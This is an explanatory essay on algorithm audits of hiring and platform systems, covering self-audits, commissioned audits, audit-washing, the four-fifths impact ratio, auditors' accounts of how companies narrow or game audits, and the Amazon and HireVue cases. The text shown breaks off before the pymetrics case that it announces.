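# Narrow Self-Audits of Algorithms and the Gaming of Audits

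## What an algorithm audit is and where it can be narrowed

An algorithm audit is a structured check of an algorithmic system against stated questions or criteria, ending in a finding. The system may rank job applicants, recommend videos, flag benefit claims for fraud or answer questions in a chat window. The word "audit" comes partly from finance, where accountants check a company's books on behalf of investors, and partly from social science, where researchers have long sent out matched applications under different names to test for discrimination. Companies that build or use algorithms often audit them themselves, or pay someone else to, and then tell the public the result. These companies decide, at least in part, what the auditors examine and what the public hears, so people may take an accurate finding as reassurance about matters nobody examined.

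Researchers disagree about how much an assessment must do to count as an audit. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic audit studies alongside the work of regulators, journalists, law firms and consultancies. They count an assessment as an audit only if it has a concrete target, compares that target with stated expectations and aims to hold someone accountable. The auditors must also be separate from the team that built the system, though they may work for the same company. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), written by four UK regulators, uses "audit" more broadly, for any assessment of an algorithmic system. A company that announces "an audit" may therefore mean any of several kinds. In what the regulators call a governance audit, the auditor reads policies and documentation. An empirical audit compares the system's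 inputs with its outputs, and a technical audit examines the data, the code and the training method.

### Who does the audit, and who pays

In a self-audit, also called a first-party or internal audit, the company's own staff do the work. In a commissioned audit, the company chooses and pays an outside firm. An outside audit is done by people with no contract with the company, such as academics, journalists, campaign groups or a regulator. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, make the same distinctions by contract, calling the three types first-, second- and third-party audits. They warn that commissioned auditors may cater to their clients.

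Statutes and press releases don't follow this scheme. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe an older convention in which "third party" covers any ostensibly independent body commissioned to do the audit. Their example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, uses the term "independent auditors". But the platforms select and pay these auditors, as *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) points out, and Birhane and colleagues class them as internal because they are under contract to the platforms. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), most algorithmic audits called "third-party" are also done by auditors whom the audited company selects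 and pays. The paper's scale of independence runs from self-review to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and has enforceable rights of access.

The same accounting firm can therefore be independent under the statute, second-party in one paper and internal in another. Knowing who chose the auditor and who paid is more useful than knowing the label. A company that can freely choose its auditor can go opinion shopping, which means looking for the auditor most likely to give a favourable finding.

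### The case for self-audits

Auditing in-house has advantages. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argued for it in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a paper with nine authors, eight of whom worked at Google. They argued that outside auditors can typically only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs, and tend to arrive after launch, when the system has already affected people. The first limit still applies to social media platforms, where the vast majority of published audits infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). Employees can inspect training data and intermediate versions of a model, question the engineers, and use their findings to persuade the company to drop a product before anyone uses it. Because they report mainly to colleagues, they can also be blunt about how the company builds its systems.

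Raji and colleagues turned this into a procedure, SMACTR, named after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrated it with a hypothetical client that wants photo booths to take a picture when the sitter smiles. An outside auditor would have to wait until the booths opened, but the internal auditors notice while mapping likely failures, before any testing, that the booths would exclude some people with autism and people from cultures where smiling for photographs is frowned on.

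Internal researchers' freedom to speak has limits. *Outsider Oversight* cites Google's dismissal of internal researchers whom it had blocked from publishing critiques of large language models, and reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Candour inside a company also does little for people outside it, and a self-audit can be good engineering but poor public evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company's own statements benefit from insider access but lack credibility, while outsiders free of conflicts of interest often lack that access.

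### The steps of an audit

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages, starting with working out which harm to look for and ending with communicating the result. Dividing it into seven steps makes the company's own choices easier to see. None of these choices is improper in itself, since every audit requires someone to make them.

Someone must first choose which system, use and place an audit will cover. A company that makes this choice can pick the product, country or period in which it expects to do well. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, German Marshall Fund, 2022) gives the example of Facebook's civil rights audit, which covered only the United States at a time when critics were also attacking the company's record abroad. A former official of the American Civil Liberties Union and a law-firm partner completed the audit in 2020, and their findings were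 harsh despite its narrow scope. Human rights groups later accused Facebook executives of delaying and narrowing a separate assessment of the company's effects in India.

Setting the criteria means deciding which harms count and what standard the system has to meet. A company can set its own targets and then meet them. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment, but the assessors measure the company against its own goals. Google once submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings over its services. Convenience can also narrow the criteria. Raji and colleagues found that internal auditors sometimes drift towards whatever is easiest to measure, and critics have faulted Twitter and Facebook for focusing on fairness while neglecting privacy and misinformation.

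The auditors can then test only the data and systems they are given access to. A company can hand over a tidy sample instead of live records, or documents instead of a working system. Even a regulator may accept such limited evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks, run on limited past data, when it assesses medical devices that use AI.

An audit has to choose a metric, and that choice favours some results over others. When a tool screens reports of child abuse, a false positive may help separate a family that could have recovered, and a false negative may leave a child in danger. A vendor that publishes only the lower of the two error rates will look careful. Raji and colleagues treat the choice between the two rates as a question about values, which nobody can answer without saying whose values apply.

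The auditors or the company choose the wording and caveats of the write-up. "We found no evidence of bias" sounds like a clean result even if the auditors had too few records to detect any. According to Brundage and colleagues, publicly available material on advanced AI systems rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

A company decides separately what to publish from an audit, and it can release a flattering summary while restricting the report itself. HireVue, which sells hiring software, did this when it advertised an audit but let readers see the result only after they signed a nondisclosure agreement.

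The last stage is repair, where the company can treat the audit as a substitute for the changes it recommends. After the 2020 civil rights audit, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not "every change they call for". UK regulators heard a similar complaint about audits in general, that people harmed by a system often have no means of redress, so nobody presses the company to act.

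### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

In audits of hiring tools, the measuring step often comes down to one piece of arithmetic. The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool passes. The impact ratio is that share divided by the share for the most-selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method works against a group. This tool just meets the threshold. If it had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78.

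A ratio of 0.8 does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. It can also hide a gap within a group. Suppose 50 of the women are white and 50 are Black, and the tool passes 26 of the white women and 14 of the Black women. The Black women's selection rate is 0.28, which is 0.56 of the men's rate of 0.5. An auditor who compares only men with women will correctly report 0.8 but miss this gap.

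The rule does not determine whether a practice is legally discriminatory. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination, allows claims of disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. Adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a third kind of claim, as the National Law Review explains. An employer can defend a practice with a low ratio by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and a claim can succeed even when the ratio is above 0.8.

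The rule is also losing official support. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the federal government adopted about 50 years ago. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the statute, has proposed rescinding them, according to *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact would remain without the guidelines. The ratio is also used elsewhere, for instance in New York City's law on hiring tools.

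### Audit-washing

In their German Marshall Fund paper, Goodman and Trehu use the term "audit-washing" for when an inadequate audit gives false assurance that a company is meeting norms or laws. As with "greenwashing", which the term is modeled on, the company can "claim credit without doing the work". They argue that a bad audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce.

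They try to guard against this by asking four questions. Who is the auditor, and what qualifications, independence and access do they have? Which parts of the system does the audit cover, and which stages from design to daily use? Why is it being done: to check compliance with a law, to test an ethical commitment, or to confirm that the system works as advertised? What methods do the auditors use, and against what standard do they judge the system?

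Goodman and Trehu apply the questions to a bill proposed in Washington, DC, in 2021 that would require businesses to audit their own algorithms for discrimination in areas such as credit, housing and jobs. The "who" is the business. The "what" includes the system's inputs and outputs but apparently not the people who act on them. The "why" is clear because civil rights law already defines the wrong. The bill doesn't specify the "how", and the results would initially go to the attorney general but not to the public. Goodman and Trehu still think self-audits might be enough here because the legal standard is settled. They would expect a different outcome for harms that are less well understood.

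Writers differ on whether audit-washing requires bad faith. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes it as something powerful interests do to create an impression of accountability. For Goodman and Trehu, it requires only a poor audit and someone who relies on it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, extends the idea to the design of auditing standards. A standard's design can contribute to audit-washing by lending credibility to audits that arguably comply with the standard but fail to deliver what its creators wanted.

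### Gaming, haste, weak rules and limits of method

Gaming an audit means arranging its scope, data, measure, auditor or publication so that the system looks better than it is. A vendor would be gaming an audit of its hiring tool if its staff calculated impact ratios for both sex and race, disliked the figures for race, and published only those for men and women.

The team may have run the quicker analysis because the launch was a week away. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of pressure inside AI companies, where safety teams may have to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a deployment date. Haste starts to become gaming when a manager sets the deadline knowing what the team will have to leave out.

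The rule the vendor followed may have required nothing more. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found that, outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, there were few specific rules for algorithm audits and no checks on who could work as an auditor. It concluded that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can provide advice but not assurance. A vendor may follow a weak rule innocently or choose it because it is weak.

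Or the vendor may hold no data on applicants' race, in which case even an honest auditor could not have produced the missing figures from the vendor's records. Every audit is also limited by its method, because nobody can test all possible inputs and a result describes the system on the day of the test. Some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily, after which the old figures may no longer hold.

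The published audit looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs outside evidence, such as an earlier draft that contains the missing table, the contract that fixed the scope, or testimony from the people who did the work. The size of the gap does not indicate the motive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had no product of its own to protect, did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of commercial facial recognition software until 2019. For years, the tests missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

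## What auditors say in interviews and surveys

Auditors see things the public rarely sees, such as contracts, gaps in the data and early drafts. Researchers and journalists have asked them what companies do to get a good result, and their answers cover every step at which a company can narrow an audit. Most auditors speak in general terms and don't name the client.

### The main studies

The broadest study is *Who Audits the Auditors?* by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022). They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that carried out algorithm audits or did closely related work, and held ten interviews with leading figures. They then sent an anonymous survey to contacts at all 189 organisations and received 152 responses, 90 of them from people in the United States. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and only 43 to 46 answered some of the most useful questions about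 audit work.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) studies auditors working under New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish the results, which are mainly impact ratios by race and sex. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool that does badly. Between July 2023 and January 2024, the researchers sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 people, most of whom worked for firms that sold audits or related services. (The February 2024 preprint gave the number as 16.) *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, draws on the same interviews and adds some quotations.

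Schiff and colleagues (2024) interviewed 34 people in seven countries about private-sector audits for *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Auditing*. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) write as auditors in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. All six worked for BABL AI, an Iowa firm that carries out bias audits under the New York law. Several well-known auditors have also spoken to journalists, among them Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who founded the audit firm ORCAA.

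### Avoiding an audit altogether

O'Neil told The Markup, in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, that she most often lost work because companies wanted to avoid a bad finding. Their lawyers tell her that if she finds a problem the company can't fix, it will lose "plausible deniability", meaning it can no longer credibly claim not to have known.

Other auditors told Costanza-Chock and colleagues much the same. Liz O'Sullivan, who then ran the audit firm Parity, said that many legal teams believe they have some protection as long as they don't know how much their models discriminate. The head of internal audit at a social media company said that companies expect to find a problem and don't want to have to fix it. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, said that lawyers would not allow even internal audits, for the same reason.

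The legal worry has some basis. An interviewee who had worked for a hiring-tool vendor told Groves that everybody was scared of publishing an impact ratio below 0.8, because it could be grounds for a lawsuit. But ignorance protects an employer less than these lawyers seem to hope. An employer that never checks its tool avoids creating a document that a rejected applicant could use in court, but it can still lose a disparate impact case.

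Companies refuse audits because of cost as well as fear of the findings. The surveyed auditors ranked clients' unwillingness and the cost of an audit as their two biggest barriers, and half the interviewees brought up cost. In New York, Groves and colleagues heard that the first hurdle was often a client asking whether the audit was a good use of resources. Some clients preferred to wait and see whether the city would fine anyone.

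New York employers could also avoid the law by deciding for themselves that it did not apply to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. One interviewee pointed out that an employer can always say a human makes the final click. Another, from an audit firm, remembered clients and prospective clients concluding that the law did not cover them.

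Some of these employers may have been right. The law's wording treats an employer that uses a model as the main basis for rejecting people differently from one that uses the same model as a minor aid. Interviewees who knew how the city wrote the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

### Narrowing the scope

A company that commissions an audit can limit its scope. O'Neil told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she feared some people in AI ethics were naive. She said they might be technically competent but could still be fooled by clients if they didn't recognize that a narrow audit can be a form of gaming.

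The survey answers are consistent with narrow audits but give little evidence about motive. Nearly three quarters of the auditors said they looked at more groups than the law protects. But when asked which protected groups they considered, more than half chose only age, race or ethnicity, and sex. About two thirds said they examined combinations such as race and sex together. The researchers couldn't check this, because very few auditors shared examples of their work.

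Companies and auditors give reasons for leaving groups out of audits. Alex Vaughan, chief science officer of the hiring-software company pymetrics, said that the law did not require its clients to test for effects on very small groups, and that small samples were a problem. Both points are fair. In a group of eight applicants, one more acceptance changes the selection rate by 12.5 percentage points, so the impact ratio means little. But an honest report would have to say that nobody knows how the tool treats that group.

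Auditors also narrow audits through their own habits. More than three quarters of those surveyed checked accuracy and fairness on training or sample data, while about half looked at the company's engineering process or at whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. Schiff and colleagues found that audits focused on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reached its result) and excluded other ethical principles. They link this focus to regulators' emphasis on technical risks, so at least some of the narrowness comes from the rules rather than the client.

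O'Neil herself recommends narrow audits for some systems. In *Auditing as policy*, a note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, O'Neil (2023) wrote that nobody can comprehensively audit something as broad as ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed. She advised regulators to list particular harms to particular groups, such as eating disorders among teenagers who use social media, and to consider them one at a time. This is consistent with her warning about gaming because the regulator would start from the most serious risks, whereas a company choosing for itself could start from the harm it is least likely to have caused.

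### Withholding data and code

Even the auditors a company hires may not get to see the system. O'Sullivan complained to The Markup that companies cite trade secrets to keep algorithms hidden. In the field scan, no in-house auditor reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of commissioned auditors and 50% of outside auditors. Only 16 commissioned and 11 outside auditors took the survey, so these percentages are rough, and one different answer among the commissioned auditors would move their figure by at least six points. The lower rate among in-house auditors still fits the case for self-audits that Raji and her colleagues at Google made in 2020.

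Auditors who work without permission run a legal risk. Deborah Raji told The Markup that auditors without access to a system's code could break laws on computer access. A journalist who audits algorithms described the same worry to Costanza-Chock and colleagues. The journalist automatically collects data from websites, often in breach of their terms of service, and US courts have disagreed about whether that violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

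In New York, auditors often had trouble with vendors. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor that built the tool may hold the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was the only adversarial party in the process, and that the audit firm had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Two others said that nondisclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access. Vendors were concerned about releasing proprietary systems or sensitive data. A vendor can have good reasons to withhold applicants' records, but withholding them also protects it from a bad audit result.

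One auditor's account suggests that clients who are reluctant to share data aren't always hiding something. The auditor said that some clients were "frugal" with their data at first but gave full access once the early results showed a problem. A client trying to hide bias would probably have shared less at that point, although these clients may have hoped that more data would overturn the finding. Another auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data.

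Auditors described clients who had never recorded applicants' race or sex. These clients argued that their tools therefore couldn't be biased, but a tool can treat groups differently even if no one records who belongs to them. Some auditors guessed race and sex from applicants' names, which New York's rules forbid.

One client without data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because women make up about half of the US population. Suppose that 600 men and 400 women apply, and that the tool selects 150 of the men and 50 of the women. The men's selection rate is 0.25 and the women's is 0.125, so the women's impact ratio is 0.5. If the employer doesn't know anyone's sex and assumes an even split among both the 1,000 applicants and the 200 people selected, each sex appears to have 500 applicants and 100 selections, and the impact ratio is 1. Any tool would pass this test, however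 biased. It is unclear whether the client understood this.

### Picking favourable records

An auditor with plenty of data can still choose which part of it to use. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that New York's guidance barely covers sampling, and that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewee added that their own firm would never do so.

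The same auditor criticised the law's choice of comparison group. Traditional analyses of disparate impact fix the protected group before anyone looks at the data. The New York method compares every group with whichever group did best, which auditors can identify only from the results. In this auditor's view, the method undermined the statistical test and made it easier to pick data to support a claim of no bias.

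These remarks show how an auditor could cherry-pick, but they are not evidence that any auditor has. They are still useful because they come from someone who had done these audits and knew where the rules had gaps. They also show why a year-to-year rise in published impact ratios would be weak evidence that hiring had become fairer.

### Controlling what the public sees

Rumman Chowdhury, who founded Parity and later led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before publication. Such reviews can be harmless, and Lam and colleagues would let the audited company check a report for factual errors and serious omissions before release. But a company may also use the review to soften a finding or stop publication. Chowdhury's account leaves open whether the companies she turned away found more accommodating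 auditors.

The public often sees nothing of an audit. The Markup reported that nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven sent some kind of documentation and four sent results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing. Yet 82% of the survey's respondents thought the law should require companies to disclose either full results or key figures.

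To explain why auditors don't insist on publication, O'Neil said that clients would not hire her if she demanded it. In an earlier interview with AlgorithmWatch, *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, she said that ORCAA had produced public-facing documentation for only one client, Rentlogic, and that even Rentlogic's contract did not require it to release the documentation.

Although New York law requires companies to publish audits of the tools it covers, Groves reports that some auditors there prepared reports that their clients chose not to publish. Some clients may have been hiding a low ratio. Others may have had no duty to publish because they had stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover it.

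Confidentiality also makes the practice harder to study. *Beyond the Checkbox* reviewed the public versions of audit reports on large online platforms but could not verify that the auditors had done what they described. It suggests that interviews would help, but that the auditors' nondisclosure agreements might make them impossible.

A company can publicise an audit too eagerly. O'Sullivan accused HireVue of turning a thoughtful analysis by ORCAA into marketing material, which she said undermined the whole field. HireVue said its press release had made the audit's limits clear.

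### Ignoring the findings

A company can also accept a critical report and change nothing. About two thirds of the surveyed auditors (28 of 43) said the company had not committed to fixing problems within a set time, and about half had no power to require changes before launch. Four in five had recommended changes that the company did not make. That last figure would include an auditor who had only ever had one suggestion rejected, and some suggestions are wrong or too expensive.

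Raji told The Markup that even a good audit may not make a company accountable, and that it was "a bit sad" to depend so much on public outcry. An internal audit lead at a technology company said that press coverage was the best way to get an issue dealt with. If so, a nondisclosure agreement that keeps a finding quiet also removes the pressure to act on it.

### How opinion shopping works

When companies shop around for a lenient auditor, standards can fall across a whole market without anyone falsifying a number. Lam and colleagues say that almost nothing stops an auditor from making an audit as easy to pass as possible to win clients.

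If a law requires employers to publish impact ratios once a year, one auditor might take an employer's spreadsheet, calculate the ratios and write a short summary. A stricter auditor would ask where the figures came from, check the calculation and ask who in the company is responsible for dealing with bias. BABL AI's own method is closer to the stricter auditor's. BABL AI asks for evidence of governance and a risk assessment as well as the ratios, even though the New York law explicitly requires only the ratios.

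Either report would satisfy the law, so the stricter one gives the employer no extra legal benefit. The stricter audit would probably require a higher fee and more staff time, and it is more likely to turn up a problem that the employer must fix or defend. The employer can talk to both firms before signing and hire the less strict one, and it doesn't have to tell anyone about the other.

Applicants and journalists can't easily tell a strict auditor's report from a lenient one's. If they could, the strict auditor could charge more because its approval would be worth more. There is no common standard for what an auditor must do, and only 7% of the auditors in the field scan used a standardised framework and set of tools. Chowdhury complained of people who "make a nice looking website and call it a day". Nondisclosure agreements also prevent auditors from comparing one another's work.

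The strict auditor therefore loses clients and must drop some checks, find the few companies that want more than the law demands, or leave the business. The lenient auditor wins clients because it asks fewer questions, though all its calculations may be honest.

The same pressure makes auditors less independent. An auditor that refuses to sell advice to the companies it audits gives up income, and two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that such advice paid better than the audit. Lam and colleagues conclude that strict independence rules become a business risk for any audit firm that adopts them voluntarily. Under the New York law, audit firms have a reason to be no more independent than it requires. Many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed already had relationships with the companies they audited. Some employers had another department of their own company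 do the audit and argued that it counted as independent.

One auditor said that working closely with clients on how they managed their data made for a better audit. That may well be true, but it means an outsider cannot tell a helpful relationship from a compromised one.

Strict auditors struggle to find customers unless lenient audits hurt the buyer, so O'Neil looked for buyers with a reason to want a strict audit. She told AlgorithmWatch that she had tried to sell audits to large companies that use hiring algorithms, arguing that they would be the ones in trouble if something went wrong, but the companies didn't believe it.

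Raising the legal minimum would help only if lawmakers chose the right one, and auditors disagree on how to write it. O'Sullivan feared that if a law merely required "audits", disingenuous businesses would rush to supply them, while O'Neil worried that lawmakers would define an audit too narrowly. In the survey, 47% of respondents wanted the law to define audits explicitly and 53% preferred standards and guidelines.

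### What happened in financial auditing

Lam and colleagues contrast their own young industry with finance, where strong independence rules have a long history. Financial auditors have been less independent than this contrast suggests. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also worked as its consultant. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid about $27 million for the consulting and $25 million for the audit, and Andersen could end up auditing work it had helped design. Even after Congress restricted such arrangements in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, auditors still depended on their clients, and government-backed inspectors repeatedly criticised them for ticking boxes.

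Experiments on financial auditors have found that this dependence has mixed effects on their judgment. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) summarises several. The incentive to keep a client made auditors more lenient, and partners whose pay depended on keeping clients required smaller corrections to the accounts. But auditors who felt more intense pressure from a client proposed larger corrections, and strong competition for promotion made auditors more cautious with an important client. A recent review of the research on independence also found mixed effects that depended on the setting.

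These experiments test whether auditors give in to pressure. Opinion shopping can work even if none do, because the client can choose an auditor who was already lenient. Auditors who resist pressure would therefore not solve the problem, and might just lose the next contract.

### How far to trust the auditors

Auditors have a financial interest in promoting audits. O'Neil's 2023 note says that ORCAA often works with regulators and lawmakers who want to require audits, and a legal requirement would bring firms like hers more work. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their business would benefit if more companies adopted audits. An auditor who complains about sloppy competitors is also promoting their own work. Some of the testimony is more believable because it does not make the auditors look good. Lam and colleagues admit that firms like their own have a reason to do the minimum. One of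 the New York interviewees, whose firm prepares companies for audits, said it was not the firm's job to satisfy job applicants' needs as well as the client's.

Auditors' stories may understate how badly companies act, because companies choose whether to hire an auditor. O'Neil told AlgorithmWatch that her clients tended to have good, thoughtful algorithms, and that the companies with the most destructive ones would never hire her. If other auditors have similar clients, their stories come from better-behaved companies. Nobody knows whether this outweighs auditors' commercial motive to exaggerate.

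These sources also rely on some of the same people. O'Neil appears in the field scan, The Markup and AlgorithmWatch. O'Sullivan appears in the field scan and The Markup, and Raji co-wrote the field scan and spoke to The Markup. The interviewees Groves thanks by name include Khoa Lam and Shea Brown of BABL AI, who helped write the account of opinion shopping. When several of these sources make the same point, they may be repeating one small group's view, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

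Researchers mainly interviewed people who sell or carry out audits, so most of what the public hears about companies' reasons, such as trade secrets and legal exposure, comes from auditors who found those reasons frustrating. The New York interviews cover only the law's first seven months, when employers and auditors were still working out what it meant. Some auditors who had published reports declined to take part, and the large consultancies that audit online platforms were not yet working under the law.

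None of these studies can show how common a tactic is. The survey percentages come closest, but they mostly measure what auditors lacked and don't show why they lacked it. The interviews are better evidence that something happened at least once. Chowdhury described jobs she had turned down, and the New York auditors described vendors they had fought and reports their clients had left unpublished. The evidence for cherry-picking and opinion shopping is weaker. The auditor who explained how to pick flattering rows did not report seeing anyone do it, and Lam and colleagues give no example of an employer that tried several auditors and hired the most lenient.

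## Three hiring tools: Amazon, HireVue and pymetrics

Auditors rarely name their clients, but the companies and dates are known for three early cases from the hiring industry, and documents are available for two of them. Amazon found that its résumé tool was biased and told nobody outside the company. HireVue commissioned an audit and advertised it in broader terms than the auditor's report supports. Pymetrics, a start-up that screened applicants with games, paid university researchers to inspect its code and let them publish. Like the auditors' testimony, these cases can't show how often such things happen, but they show in more detail how they happen. They also became public for unusual reasons. Amazon insiders talked to a reporter, HireVue wanted publicity, and pymetrics invited academics in, so the cases don't represent companies that checked their tools and kept quiet.

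### Amazon's résumé tool

Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that an Amazon team began building programs in 2014 to pick out the best job applicants. Five people familiar with the project described it anonymously. The team, which grew to about a dozen people in Edinburgh, created 500 models for particular jobs and places. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and rated applicants from one to five stars.

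By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs favoured men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the programs neutral towards those terms, but the team couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. They already favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which few people would think to put on a list of gendered terms.

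Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias but also because the models often recommended unqualified people and, by the end, produced results that seemed almost random. Amazon would have found it harder to give up a biased tool that reliably found good engineers, and nobody knows whether it would have done so.

Dastin doesn't describe how Amazon found the bias. The company may have run a formal self-audit, or engineers may have noticed odd results. Either way, people with access to the models found a fault that a rejected applicant could hardly have discovered, which is the main advantage that Raji and her Google colleagues claimed for internal audits. The public learned of the fault in October 2018, about three years after Amazon did.

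How much the silence mattered depends on whether the tool affected anyone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute this. Some women may therefore have lost interviews partly because of a ranking they didn't know about. Amazon released no figures that would show whether this happened.

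One of the sources said Amazon kept a "much-watered down version" of the tool for simple chores such as removing duplicate profiles. Another said the company had formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

### What ORCAA examined at HireVue

HireVue records job interviews on video and sells software that can score them. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reported that only about 20% of HireVue's customers used the scoring, but it had drawn heavy criticism, partly because some models analysed applicants' faces. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US non-profit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the practice was unfair and deceptive. HireVue denied breaking the law. It hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm, which carried out an audit in April and May 2020.

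ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) is an eight-page report that covers only one use of HireVue's pre-built assessments, hiring people early in their careers, including students on college campuses. The software scored each applicant on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability, based on their recorded answers and performance in games. The employer then interviewed the highest-ranked applicants in person, rejected the lowest-ranked and passed the rest to a human reviewer.

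ORCAA did not examine HireVue's custom assessments, which predict something the client chooses, such as sales or how long an employee will stay. These may carry more risk because a custom model can learn from the client's records, and Amazon's models went wrong by learning from the company's past applicants.

ORCAA also looked at validity only in a limited sense. It asked whether the algorithm met fair-hiring standards while predicting the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but not whether people with high scores turned out to be good at the job. An algorithm could therefore pass by accurately copying reviewers who were poor judges of applicants.

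The audit had four steps, which ORCAA described as "an extended conversation":

1. ORCAA defined the use case and read documents that HireVue supplied.
2. It asked people with a stake in the software how it could fail and what that would mean for them. They included HireVue's own teams, a client, a researcher on AI fairness and three organisations that spoke for minority or neuro-atypical applicants. One of the three had already reviewed interview questions for HireVue.
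3. It set out these people and their worries on a grid, called an ethical matrix, and discussed with HireVue which worries were most pressing.
4. It worked with HireVue on lists of repairs.

The process turned up at least one problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they had too little content, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue then let the algorithm score short answers, which closed the gap. But ORCAA did not report whether the algorithm scored these applicants higher or lower than a human reviewer would have.

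ORCAA mostly described what HireVue was already doing about bias in the scores. HireVue compared pass rates by gender, age, race and ethnicity, and tested whether chance could explain the gaps. It would not release an assessment that showed a large and statistically significant gap. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, it would advise the client not to use the assessment to reject people. The only impact ratio in the report is a made-up example of 0.93, so readers can't see how close any real assessment came to 0.8.

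ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also wrote that HireVue ensures that "every assessment" meets the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age. That seems a broader claim than an audit of one use case can support. At the end, ORCAA said it had taken HireVue's word on which repairs were complete and had not checked them independently.

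### The dispute over HireVue's publicity

In its January 2021 press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's main finding as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had written "The assessments", which in context meant pre-built assessments for early-career applicants. With HireVue's substitution, the finding could be read as covering everything the company sold. HireVue did identify the early-career assessment in the next sentence, but called it "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

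Critics accused HireVue of a publicity stunt. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any type of audit, including one of its whole process, and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case to make the discussion concrete. She repeated that the case was representative and said it overlapped substantially with the assessments most applicants took. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment.

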